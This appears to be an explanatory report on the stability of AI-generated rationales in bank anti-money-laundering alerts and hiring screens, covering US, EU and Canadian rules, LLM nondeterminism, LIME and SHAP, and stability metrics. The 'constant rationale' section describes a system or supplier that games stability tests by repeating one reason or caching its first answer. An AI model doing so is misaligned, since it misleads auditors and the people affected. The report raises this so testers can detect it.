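Federal regulations require the bank to keep a copy of the SAR and its supporting documentation for five years from the filing date. That documentation counts as part of the filing under the regulations, so FinCEN, law enforcement agencies and examiners can obtain it on request. In 2007 guidance, FinCEN described supporting documentation as the records that helped the bank decide to file. A rationale that an investigator read before recommending a SAR seems to fit that description. If it does, a bank that deletes the rationale and generates another when an agency asks hasn't kept the record the regulations require.

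The grocer would probably not get the rationale by suing. In *Cotton v. PrivateBancorp* (2002), a federal district court held that a party to a lawsuit can obtain ordinary business records, such as account statements, but not drafts or other material that would reveal a SAR. A rationale recommending that the bank file a report looks like the second kind. A statute also shields banks from civil suits over their reports. Appeals courts disagree on whether the bank must have acted in good faith. *Lopez v. First Union* (1997) required it, but *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999) did not. Dana's lawyer could show a jury two inconsistent reasons. The grocer has no comparable way to do that with a SAR, so if anyone catches the inconsistency, it will probably be the bank's own staff or an examiner.

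### What the bank may tell the grocer

Confidentiality covers the SAR and any information that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking agencies on September 2, gives examples of what bank staff may normally discuss with a customer. They can ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, and they can explain that the bank is closing the account over suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. The agencies accept that a customer who knows the rules might work out from the facts that the bank has filed a SAR, but they don't count sharing those facts alone as disclosing the SAR.

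An investigator can therefore call the grocer and ask why he keeps depositing a little less than $10,000. The grocer would presumably mention his insurance. The call would test the stated reason against information from outside the model, which rerunning the model can't do. The joint statement doesn't require this call, but an investigator who makes it has to be careful not to reveal a report during the call.

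If the bank closes his account, it may tell him why, though the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't require it to. If the rationale is unstable, he could hear two different explanations. A branch employee might cite his cash deposits, and a call-centre employee working from a regenerated rationale might cite his change of address. The agencies connect their statement to a 2025 executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", and a customer who heard both explanations might well suspect that the real reason was his politics or religion.

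### Alerts the bank closes without a report

Most alerts never lead to a SAR. In their October 2025 answers, FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file. FinCEN had previously encouraged this documentation but never required it. A bank that chooses to document the decision can usually use "a short, concise statement", with more detail for complicated investigations. The agencies presented this as a clarification of existing law.

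If the model recommends escalating the grocer's alert and the bank files a suspicious activity report, the bank probably has to keep the rationale for five years. If another run recommends dismissing the alert and the investigator agrees, the bank can lawfully keep no written reason, so an examiner has nothing to compare with the reason in a similar case. This gap matters because a wrongly closed alert may let money laundering continue unreported.

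The agencies have a sensible reason for the policy. Investigators close large numbers of false alarms, and writing a paragraph about each one takes time away from the cases that matter to the police. A language model weakens this argument because it can write the paragraph with almost no effort from the investigator. But someone would still have to check the paragraph, and an unchecked explanation in the file could be worse than none.

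### The 2026 guidance on models

Until April 17, 2026, the main US document on how banks should manage models was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, the supervisor of national banks) issued in 2011. It called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked. A 2021 statement explained how the same principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then replaced both with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They now write only that adequate documentation helps a bank manage its models.

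SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design and assumptions, outcomes analysis compares its outputs with what happened, and ongoing monitoring looks for deterioration after launch. The agencies mention interpretability once, under conceptual soundness, where they note that "interpretability measures" may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory. A validator could use this to justify testing which inputs drive a risk score. But the agencies set no standard for the reason attached to an individual flag, and don't discuss whether that reason should stay the same.

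Outcomes analysis is also harder in anti-money-laundering work than in lending. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but the bank may never learn whether the grocer was evading the reporting limit, because police seldom tell a bank what became of its report. With so little feedback, a validator has more reason to examine the rationales, but SR 26-2 contains little guidance on how to do so.

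It may not apply to the grocer's alert. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. They exclude fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. The filter that flagged the grocer's deposits appears to be a fixed rule of this kind, unless the bank chose its limits by statistical analysis. The language model that wrote the rationale is also excluded, because a footnote rules out generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence). If the bank had a conventional machine-learning score between the filter and the language model, only that score would be in scope.

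For everything outside the guidance, the same footnote sets only one expectation, that a bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". The bank therefore has to decide for itself how much checking its language model needs.

Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. In rules adopted in 2021, they had already told examiners not to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. But under another footnote, they can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of models. An examiner who objects to the grocer's rationale would therefore have to connect the objection to a legal duty, such as the duty to report suspicious activity.

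In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

The OCC has since given its examiners a more specific framework (OCC, 2026) for banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. The framework covers agentic systems and has sections on testing, human control, documentation and auditability, and internal audit, along with an illustrative method for sorting systems by risk. The uses it lists include fraud detection and risk management but not anti-money-laundering work, though the list isn't exhaustive. An examiner at a national bank therefore has a basis for asking how the bank tests and documents the system that wrote the grocer's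 rationale, even though SR 26-2 excludes that system.

### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

Every US bank must have an anti-money-laundering programme with written procedures, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, proposed in April 2026, would change how examiners and auditors judge these programmes. The proposal is based on a distinction between establishing a programme, which means designing it properly and keeping it current, and maintaining it, which means carrying it out "in all material respects".

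A bank that fails to establish a programme would remain fully exposed to enforcement. Once a bank has established one, FinCEN and the banking agencies could take significant action over how the bank carries it out only for a "significant or systemic" failure, which FinCEN contrasts with isolated, technical or immaterial problems. The banking agencies would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a significant supervisory action. An examiner's informal comments would not count as such an action.

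An unstable reason in the grocer's file would almost certainly be an isolated problem. The problem might be systemic if the model's reasons for dismissing alerts varied so much that investigators routinely closed cases the bank's procedures require them to escalate. FinCEN's examples of systemic failures include staff who do not follow procedures consistently and monitoring systems that miss material volumes of transactions. Those examples concern what the bank does, so a reviewer would have to show that the unstable reasons led to bad decisions.

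FinCEN also wants to limit reviewers' discretion. It says that neither an examiner nor an auditor should "substitute his or her own subjective judgment" for the bank's, and that independent testing should use objective criteria. This may protect a bank whose rationales a reviewer merely finds unconvincing, but it leaves room for a stability test, which is about as objective as a test of reasons can be. A tester can run the grocer's alert 20 times, sort the results by reason code and report that structuring came first in 11 of them. Two testers would get roughly the same answer, though they might well disagree about whether the rationale was persuasive.

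The tester would still need a standard for how many runs out of 20 are enough. If the bank's procedures set one, the tester can apply it. Otherwise, a tester who insists on 18 is arguably doing what FinCEN objects to.

The proposal generally supports the use of AI. FinCEN encourages banks to consider generative AI, among other tools, and promises that responsible experiments will not by themselves increase a bank's risk of significant action. In deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider innovative work with demonstrable results, such as "effective use of artificial intelligence", among other factors. A bank would therefore be credited for results, and FinCEN does not require stable or faithful explanations for this. FinCEN also shares the industry's concern that model risk guidance may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to anti-money-laundering work, which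 suggests that it won't press for SR 26-2 to cover language models in this area.

FinCEN warns banks not to automatically dismiss possible structuring as a low-value matter without checking for a link to other crimes, such as drug trafficking. Together with the October 2025 answers, this warning means that someone has to look at the grocer's particular circumstances before the bank reports him or closes the alert.

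None of this is in force, and FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final rule. Comments on its proposal closed on June 9, 2026. The FDIC, the OCC and the credit union regulator proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The consultancy K2 Integrity (2026) notes that, as proposed, FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the final rule is issued, so banks would not have to comply before December 2027.

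### Whether unstable reasons can still become findings

The US changes make it less likely that an unstable rationale will become a finding, which is a problem that a reviewer formally records and expects the bank to fix. The agencies have left language models out of their main guidance, and a bank need not write down why it closed an alert. If FinCEN finalises its proposal, the grocer's file will usually merit an informal comment at most. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has objected to the broader trend. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, she has called on regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

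Others think the changes mainly shift responsibility to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) concludes that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks of generative AI. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adds in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools they can use to check AI systems.

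Bank examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group, which Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Many of those banks are small, and state-chartered banks usually have a federal supervisor as well, so the 79% overstates how much of the industry's money the states oversee. But the new state material means that a bank too small for SR 26-2 may still face detailed questions about its language model.

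An auditor seems most likely to reach a finding by showing that the bank didn't follow its own written procedures. Suppose those procedures require a reason supported by the file for every escalation, and require the same reason code to come back in at least 18 of 20 reruns. The grocer's alert, at 11 of 20, fails the bank's own test, so an auditor can report the failure without substituting their own judgement for the bank's. The same result wouldn't breach procedure at a bank that uses the same model but has set no such test.

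This gives banks an incentive to promise as little as possible. FinCEN's proposal limits how little they can promise, because procedures must be "reasonably designed" and the limits on enforcement don't protect a bank that never established a proper programme. FinCEN also warns against "paper programs" that meet the requirements only on their face. An examiner could argue that a bank's programme is badly designed if its investigators rely on a model's reasons and nobody checks whether those reasons are good. That argument seems fair, but nobody has yet tested it on a language model's reasons.

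Ignoring an internal warning about unstable reasons may be riskier for a bank than the instability itself. FinCEN names independent testing as one way a bank learns that it isn't carrying out its programme, and a bank that doesn't reasonably address such a warning would risk significant action. If an internal auditor reports that the model's reasons change in nearly half of reruns, the bank needs to respond. It could show that the variation does no harm because investigators reach their own conclusions from the deposits and the customer's file, or it could fix the system.

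Banks also have to be candid about where a reason came from. Morrison Foerster describes a $50 million settlement in July 2026 between Swedbank and New York's financial regulator, which had accused the bank of withholding information about its relationships with a law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. The penalty was for a lack of candour, not for the underlying anti-money-laundering conduct. The case did not involve AI, but a bank would create a similar problem if it gave an examiner a regenerated rationale as though an investigator had relied on it. Labelling the new text with the date the model wrote it would avoid this.

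### Europe and Canada

If the grocer banked in Vienna, he would soon have a right to some of the reasons that an American bank is merely free to give him. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, applies from July 10, 2027, and replaces a system in which 27 countries had each developed their own rules (International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026)). Article 76(5) allows banks to make decisions with automated processes, including AI, under three conditions:

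- The system may use only data that the bank gathered through its customer checks under the regulation.
- A person must meaningfully intervene in any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks someone.
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

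The grocer still couldn't learn about a report. But if the bank closed his account over the same five deposits, he could ask why. The bank would have to answer without revealing any report, much as an American bank must if it chooses to explain. If the bank generated a new answer for each request, it would have the same problem as an employer that generated a new answer each time Dana asked.

But Article 76(5) concerns the decision the bank reached with a person involved, so the bank has a good argument that this person's reasons are the ones that count. If an employee read the file, considered the insurance note and still closed the account for reasons she wrote down, it may not matter that the model's rationale varied. If she approved whatever the model recommended, the bank would have trouble showing meaningful intervention. Courts will have to settle how much an employee must do for her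 intervention to count as meaningful.

The EU's AI Act probably adds little here. Its list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but doesn't mention monitoring for money laundering. The right to an explanation in Article 86, which will help applicants like Dana, covers only systems on that list. The GDPR may still help the grocer if he trades under his own name, because it protects individuals, not companies. Article 76(5) refers simply to the customer, so a grocery that operates as a company could use it too.

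European banks will also have to keep more records, because Article 77 of the new regulation requires them to record their assessments of suspicious activity, including the information they considered and the result, whether or not they file a report. This is nearly the opposite of the October 2025 answers in the United States. A supervisor in Vienna could compare a bank's reasons for closing one grocer's alert with its reasons for reporting another's. Ante Žigman, who heads Croatia's financial services supervisor, suggests in *Stronger cooperation on EU level has no alternative in money laundering fight* (2026) that explainability may be the most challenging demand on AI in this field.

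Canada regulates the model more closely than the United States does, but gives the customer no comparable right to reasons. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on May 1, 2027, and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning and, unlike SR 26-2's, does not exclude generative AI. The superintendent expects institutions to match their controls to each model's risk and to consider how well they can explain its outputs. A Canadian bank would therefore have to include the grocer's language model in its ordinary validation. A different agency, FINTRAC, supervises banks' anti-money-laundering compliance and receives their reports. One regulator could therefore examine how the model produces its reasons while the other examines the report that uses them.

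## How to measure whether a rationale is stable

A bank that requires the same reason code in 18 of 20 reruns has to decide what counts as a rerun, what may differ between runs, and when two reasons are the same. An employer testing Dana's rationale has to make the same choices. These choices can greatly change a system's score, so it helps to know where the variation comes from before interpreting it.

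### Where a language model's reasons vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model has written "Limited evidence of" about Dana and gives "automated" a 55% probability of coming next and "backend" 40%. The random pick then determines which reason the employer stores.

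At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. The output can still vary because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Dana's rationale can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output.

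Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the tokens a small model chose when it processed each prompt alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% where the top two tokens were closest in score. Such changes are rare, but a rationale takes dozens of steps, and one changed token near the start can lead to a different reason.

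The wording of the prompt, the order of the material and details irrelevant to the job can also change what a model writes. Roy and colleagues found that when a model has to choose between two résumés, their order significantly alters which one it selects. Order probably affects the model's reasons too. An update to the model, the prompt or the screening rules can change the reasons for every applicant at once.

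### How LIME and SHAP arrive at reasons

Many bank models take columns of numbers and return a score, with no text. An attribution method then estimates how much each input contributed to the score, and the top inputs become the rationale, sometimes after a language model puts them into sentences. LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods, and the common versions of both use random sampling.

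*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which creates many random variants of a case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the variants closest to the original. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that approximates the model's behaviour around that case. LIME reports the inputs with the largest weights in this formula as the reasons.

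Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise". In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran it 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, generating 1,000 variants of the case each time. Only three inputs consistently made the top five. The researchers' version checks whether the leading input's advantage over the runner-up would hold with a fresh set of variants, and creates more variants if it wouldn't. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of variants required. If two inputs matter equally, no number is enough, so Zhou and colleagues suggest setting a cap.

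*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP takes the difference between a case's score and the average score and divides it among the model's inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.

Suppose the bank's model scores customers from 0 to 100 for money-laundering risk using only two inputs, deposits near $10,000 and the share of takings that comes in cash. The average customer scores 20 and the grocer scores 74. The expected score is 50 given only the grocer's deposits and 40 given only his cash share.

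If the deposits come first, they add 30 points (from 20 to 50) and the cash share adds the remaining 24. If the cash share comes first, it adds 20 and the deposits add 34. SHAP averages the two orders and credits the deposits with 32 points and the cash share with 22. Together these make 54, exactly the difference between 20 and 74. For input *i* out of *M* inputs, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

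The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the expected score given only the inputs in S. The factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

With 15 inputs there are 32,768 sets, and the number doubles with each further input. Kernel SHAP, a widely used version that works with any model, therefore estimates the contributions from a sample of sets. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) shows how Kernel SHAP would choose 1,200 of them. It would take all 240 sets that have one or two inputs present or one or two missing, then draw the other 960 at random from the rest. Two runs on the same grocer use different sets and can produce different top inputs.

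A larger sample helps because most of the error is random variation of this kind, at least in the census example that *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) examined. Kelodjou and colleagues eliminate the variation by stopping at a point such as 240, where every run uses the same sets. A bank could also fix the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Every run would then match, but only because each used the same random draws, and the estimate would be no more accurate.

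### Correlated inputs and the choice of comparison

Removing the sampling still leaves the question of how an attribution method should divide credit between related inputs. Customers with many near-limit deposits, for example, also tend to have a high cash share. In an example from *Feature Importance* (2023), several identical inputs share one effect and split the Shapley value equally, so with ten copies, each gets a tenth.

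Splitting one input into several overlapping ones can change the principal reason for a score. Suppose a grocer's cash activity contributes 30 points to his score and his recent change of address contributes 14. If the bank replaces its single cash column with three that overlap heavily, each might contribute 10. The address would then be the top input, even though his score has hardly changed and cash still contributes about twice as much in total.

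Retraining can have a similar effect, since a model can rely on either of two correlated inputs and score customers almost identically. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared different models of credit card default and found that the strongest and weakest inputs tended to keep their rank, while the ranks of the others varied a lot. This matters to a lender that has to list several reasons for a refusal.

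One remedy is to group related inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a credit model's inputs into six blocks and scores each block as a whole. Six blocks can be combined in only 64 ways, so the method can calculate every combination instead of sampling. But it explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with others who passed. Recalibrating the model can change who is in that group, and so could change the reasons the applicant is given.

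Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of such assumptions. When a set leaves out an input, someone using SHAP has to choose whether to fill it in with values from customers in general or with values typical of customers who resemble this one. The two choices generally agree only if the inputs are independent, which they seldom are in a bank's data. A reviewer who gets two different SHAP explanations for the grocer should first check whether both used the same settings.

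### Running the test

The test compares many rationales for one case, changing one thing at a time so the tester can tell what caused any difference.

1. Save exactly what reached the model, along with the prompt, the rules, the model version and the settings. For a résumé, this means the text after file conversion.
2. Run the case repeatedly with nothing changed, to get a baseline.
3. Change one source of variation and repeat the same number of runs.
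4. Convert every rationale to reason codes.
5. Count the runs that reached a different decision, set them aside, and compare the reasons in the rest.

The baseline, repeated runs of the same unchanged text, is easy to skip. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text alone twice before running it in a batch. The two solo runs always matched, so the researchers could attribute any later change to the batch. Repeated runs of a model that samples its words at random won't match as consistently, and a tester who hasn't measured that variation may wrongly attribute it to a typo in the text.

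For the third step, the changes might look like this.

| Source of variation | What the tester changes |
|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Nothing, or only the random seed |
| Server load | The batch size, with the temperature at zero |
| Prompt wording | One instruction, rephrased with the same meaning |
| Order of inputs | The order of résumé sections, or of documents in the customer's file |
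| Irrelevant details | The layout, a typo or a synonym |
| Sampling in LIME or Kernel SHAP | The seed, then the number of samples |
| Correlated inputs | The training sample, or whether related inputs form one block |
| Updates | The model version or the prompt version, but not both together |

A tester should use cases of realistic length and run them both when the system is busy and when it is quiet, because length and load can affect the results. In one model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, the rounding differences disappeared at a length of 512 tokens but came back at 384 with smaller batches.

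Deciding which changes are irrelevant takes judgement. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered texts in several ways, including swapping letters, substituting synonyms, translating the texts into German and back, and deleting up to 20% of the words. Dana's résumé has only one line about testing, and a deletion could remove it. If the rationale then went from "limited evidence" to "no evidence" of testing, that change would be correct. Chen and Xiao used an automatic check to discard any version of a résumé whose evidence had changed. Someone who knows the job could do the same by hand for a small sample.

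Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that they could trace a changed reason to the changed text. This is sensible for finding a cause, but if the employer runs its tool at a higher temperature, the tester should use that setting too, because applicants are screened at it.

Measured stability depends heavily on whether models must choose their reasons from a fixed list of codes. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY asked models twice for the three factors that most influenced a decision (*Necessary or Sufficient?*, 2026). When the models could use their own words, 93% of the positions in the list changed on one task and 86% on another. When they had to choose from fixed names, about 24% changed on both tasks. Much of the apparent instability was presumably paraphrase, but some of the drop may have occurred because a model choosing from 18 names has fewer possible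 answers.

If the system writes free text, someone has to assign the codes afterwards, ideally without knowing which run a rationale came from. The codes must separate different reasons but not different wordings of the same reason. A single code for "insufficient experience" would hide a switch from too little testing experience to too little backend experience. But if "limited testing" and "little testing" had separate codes, a rewording would be counted as a change of reason.

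The last step follows another of Zhang and colleagues' measures, which counts changed reasons only when the decision stayed the same, because a different decision normally needs a different reason. But a tester who reports only the runs with the same decision can make a bad system look good. If Dana passes in three runs out of ten and the other seven all cite testing, those seven reasons agree perfectly, but the bigger problem is that she might have passed on another run.

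### Agreement on the principal reason

Sam applies for another job with Dana's employer. His résumé shows an 18-month gap in employment and lacks a certificate requested in the advertisement. The tester runs the résumé through the model ten times with nothing changed, and the model rejects him every time. The main reason is the gap in six of the rationales and the missing certificate in the other four.

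The simplest measure takes every possible pair of runs and asks how often the two agree. If *n* is the number of runs and *n*ₖ is the number that give reason *k*, then:

Agreement = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Ten runs make 45 pairs. The decision is the same in all 45, so decision agreement is 45/45, or 1. The six runs whose principal reason is the gap form 15 pairs, and the four whose principal reason is the certificate form 6. Agreement on the principal reason is therefore (15 + 6)/45, or about 0.47.

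That score is close to the lowest possible when runs split between two reasons, since an even split of five and five would give 0.44. A bank that gets the same code in 18 of 20 runs, and a second code in the other two, scores 0.81. A report could also state that 60% of Sam's rationales cite the gap, which is just as accurate but sounds much better, so a reviewer should ask which figure the report is using.

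Ten runs also give only a rough estimate. If the model names the gap in six of them, its long-run rate of doing so could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The 45 pairs all come from the same ten runs, so they are not 45 independent pieces of evidence. To judge the whole system, a tester needs many applicants and many runs for each.

Zhang and colleagues use a related measure when they compare each original text with one altered version. Their flip rate is the share of cases in which the top reason changes:

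Flip rate = (number of cases whose top reason changed) / (number of cases)

Both measures use only the top reason. If every rationale for Sam mentions both the gap and the certificate, and only their order varies, his score is still 0.47.

### Overlap between sets of reasons

Jaccard overlap compares whole lists. It divides the number of reasons that two rationales share by the number that appear in either:

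J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one run gives reasons {A, B, C, D} and another gives {A, B, E, F}, they share two of six distinct reasons, so the overlap is 2/6 = 0.33. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines another measure, feature agreement, which divides the number of shared reasons by the length of one list and gives 2/4 = 0.5 for the same pair. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would pass on feature agreement but fail on overlap.

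For more than two runs, the tester can average the score over all pairs of runs, or do as Kelodjou and colleagues did and divide the number of reasons common to every run by the number that appear in any run. They got 0.74 for 20 Kernel SHAP explanations of one case. Their version is stricter because a single odd run can remove a reason from the common set for good. More runs can lower the score but never raise it, so scores from 10 runs and from 100 are not comparable.

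Jaccard overlap does not account for order. Two rationales that list the gap and the certificate in opposite orders score a perfect 1, even if the employer's letter to Sam quotes only the first reason. It also penalises extra length, so adding a true but minor third reason to one of the rationales lowers the score to 0.67.

### Correlation between rankings

LIME and SHAP can rank every input, so a tester can compare complete rankings. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses Spearman's rank correlation for this. If *d* is the difference between an input's two ranks and *m* is the number of inputs:

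ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / m(m² − 1)

The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The formula assumes no ties. Suppose two runs rank the grocer's ten inputs identically except that near-limit deposits and change of address swap first and second place. Each has moved by one, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/990 = 0.99. The correlation would also be 0.99 if the ninth and tenth inputs had swapped instead, even though the first swap changes the bank's principal reason and the second affects only inputs that no one will read about.

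Kendall's W extends the idea to any number of runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that W can't distinguish explanations that rank the inputs the same way but give them different weights, as when the deposits lead by 20 points in one run and by 1 in the next. Ranking by size alone can also hide a change of direction, where an input counts against the grocer in one run and in his favour in another, so the signs are worth checking separately.

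### Similarity of meaning

If nobody has assigned codes, software can compare the texts themselves. It turns each rationale into a list of numbers, or vector, and measures the angle between the two:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

*RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of explanations for shopping recommendations, uses the simplest vectors, which count words. Word counts can be badly misleading for short rationales. "Limited evidence of automated testing" and "Limited evidence of backend experience" give different reasons, but they share three of their five words and score 3/5 = 0.60. "Limited evidence of automated testing" and "Little testing experience" give the same reason, but they share only one word and score 0.26.

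Vectors from a language model capture meaning better, but two sentences about an applicant's shortcomings will still have similar vectors. There is also no natural passing score. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered the same 44 questions about a paper eight times. Across all 28 pairs of runs, the average similarity was 0.66 overall but 0.92 for factual questions such as the paper's publication details. A tester should measure what score a known change of reason gets before setting a threshold. Even then, similarity is more useful for finding pairs that a person should read than for deciding whether the reason changed.

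### When a reason should change

If Dana sends a new résumé showing two years of test automation, the rationale should no longer cite "limited evidence of automated testing." If the clerk's note about the insurance was missing from the grocer's first run and present in the second, that rationale should probably change too. Only a counterfactual check, which changes a relevant fact on purpose, would reveal a rationale that fails to change when it should.

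Sam's case may be harder. Suppose the employer's rules reject anyone who has an unexplained gap of more than a year or lacks the certificate, and Sam meets both criteria for rejection. Then all ten rationales are true, and the model has mentioned one of two sufficient reasons each time.

Pawar and colleagues offer a way to describe this. They score a factor's necessity as the share of trials in which changing it changes the output. They score its sufficiency as the share in which the output stays the same when they keep the factor and remove the other changeable information. Under the employer's two rules, the gap has a necessity of 0, because Sam would still fail without it, and a sufficiency of 1. The certificate gets the same scores. (For a rejection, the tester should replace the other information with acceptable values instead of deleting it, since an almost blank résumé would fail anyway.)

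A points system could give the opposite result. Suppose Sam would score 80 with neither problem, loses 15 points for each, and needs 60 to pass. With one problem he scores 65 and passes, and with both he scores 50 and fails. Each reason is now necessary and neither is sufficient, so a rationale that names only one is incomplete on every run.

The agreement score is 0.47 in both cases, and it would also be 0.47 if neither the gap nor the certificate influenced the model. An employer that says both reasons were sufficient therefore needs to have tested that claim, because the split between the two reasons isn't evidence for it.

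Even if the employer is right, naming one reason at random can hurt Sam. He might spend six months earning the certificate, apply again, and learn that the gap would have ruled him out anyway. The obvious fix is to list every sufficient reason in the rationale, using a fixed order for reasons of equal weight. Sam's ten rationales would then match completely, without changing how the model decides.

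### A constant rationale

A program could get a perfect score on almost all of these measures without looking at the applicant or the customer. If it attached the sentence "Limited evidence of automated testing" to every rejection, its agreement, Jaccard overlap and cosine similarity would all be 1, and its flip rate would be 0. If it printed the same ranking of inputs for every customer, its rank correlation would be 1.

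*When Stability Fails* (2026) tested language models on a scientific task with a statistical reference answer, and often found that their outputs were highly stable but agreed poorly with the reference. Pawar and colleagues warn that a model may repeat the same ranking while its output depends more on other factors. A supplier could also store the first rationale and return it whenever the same résumé is submitted, which would pass any number of identical reruns. Changing one irrelevant character in the résumé might expose this.

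By comparing different applicants, a tester can catch the crudest cases, in which a rationale is stable because the model gives nearly everyone the same reason. Suppose that, averaged over many applicants, two runs on the same person agree on the principal reason 47% of the time, while runs on two different rejected people agree 40% of the time. Most of the agreement comes from the model often citing a few common reasons. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the improvement over the baseline by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (0.47 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.12. If the model gives every rejected applicant the same reason, both figures are 1 and the formula gives 0/0, so the rationale's perfect stability provides no information about any individual.

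A reason that is the same for every rejection could still be correct. If the job requires a nursing licence and every rejected applicant lacks one, "no nursing licence" is the right reason each time. The only way to check is to read the applications.

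## What experiments have found about unstable rationales

Experiments show that a system can give different reasons for the same decision even when nothing relevant has changed. Nobody seems to have published how often this happens in the software that employers and banks use. Most of the tests use data from outside hiring and anti-money-laundering screening, and those on résumés mostly measure scores or decisions instead of reasons.

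Zhang and colleagues come closest to a report from practice, in a brief remark in their study of text classifiers. The study comes from Workday, the company Mobley is suing. They applied classifiers to HR cases and financial compliance screening. Some met their accuracy thresholds, but auditors objected to the rationales because correcting a typo significantly changed the reason given for a risk flag. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many auditors objected, how many flags they examined or how accurate the classifiers were.

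### One applicant, five explanations

SHAP provides the clearest evidence, because a tester can repeat an explanation while holding the model, the person and the prediction fixed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, trained models on four public datasets, two of them about credit, and explained each prediction five times. The five runs differed mainly in the background sample, the 100 past cases that supply values for any inputs SHAP leaves out.

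In one example, a model rejected an applicant from German Credit, a dataset of about 1,000 loans, with high confidence. One run gave loan size, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. Another gave savings, checking account status and credit history instead.

That applicant was not typical of the dataset. With the same kind of model, a neural network for tabular data, each German Credit applicant's overall leading reason ranked first in about 96% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, it ranked first in 70%. Two runs on the same borrower gave different top reasons 42.9% of the time, which makes the agreement score about 0.57, compared with 0.47 for Sam.

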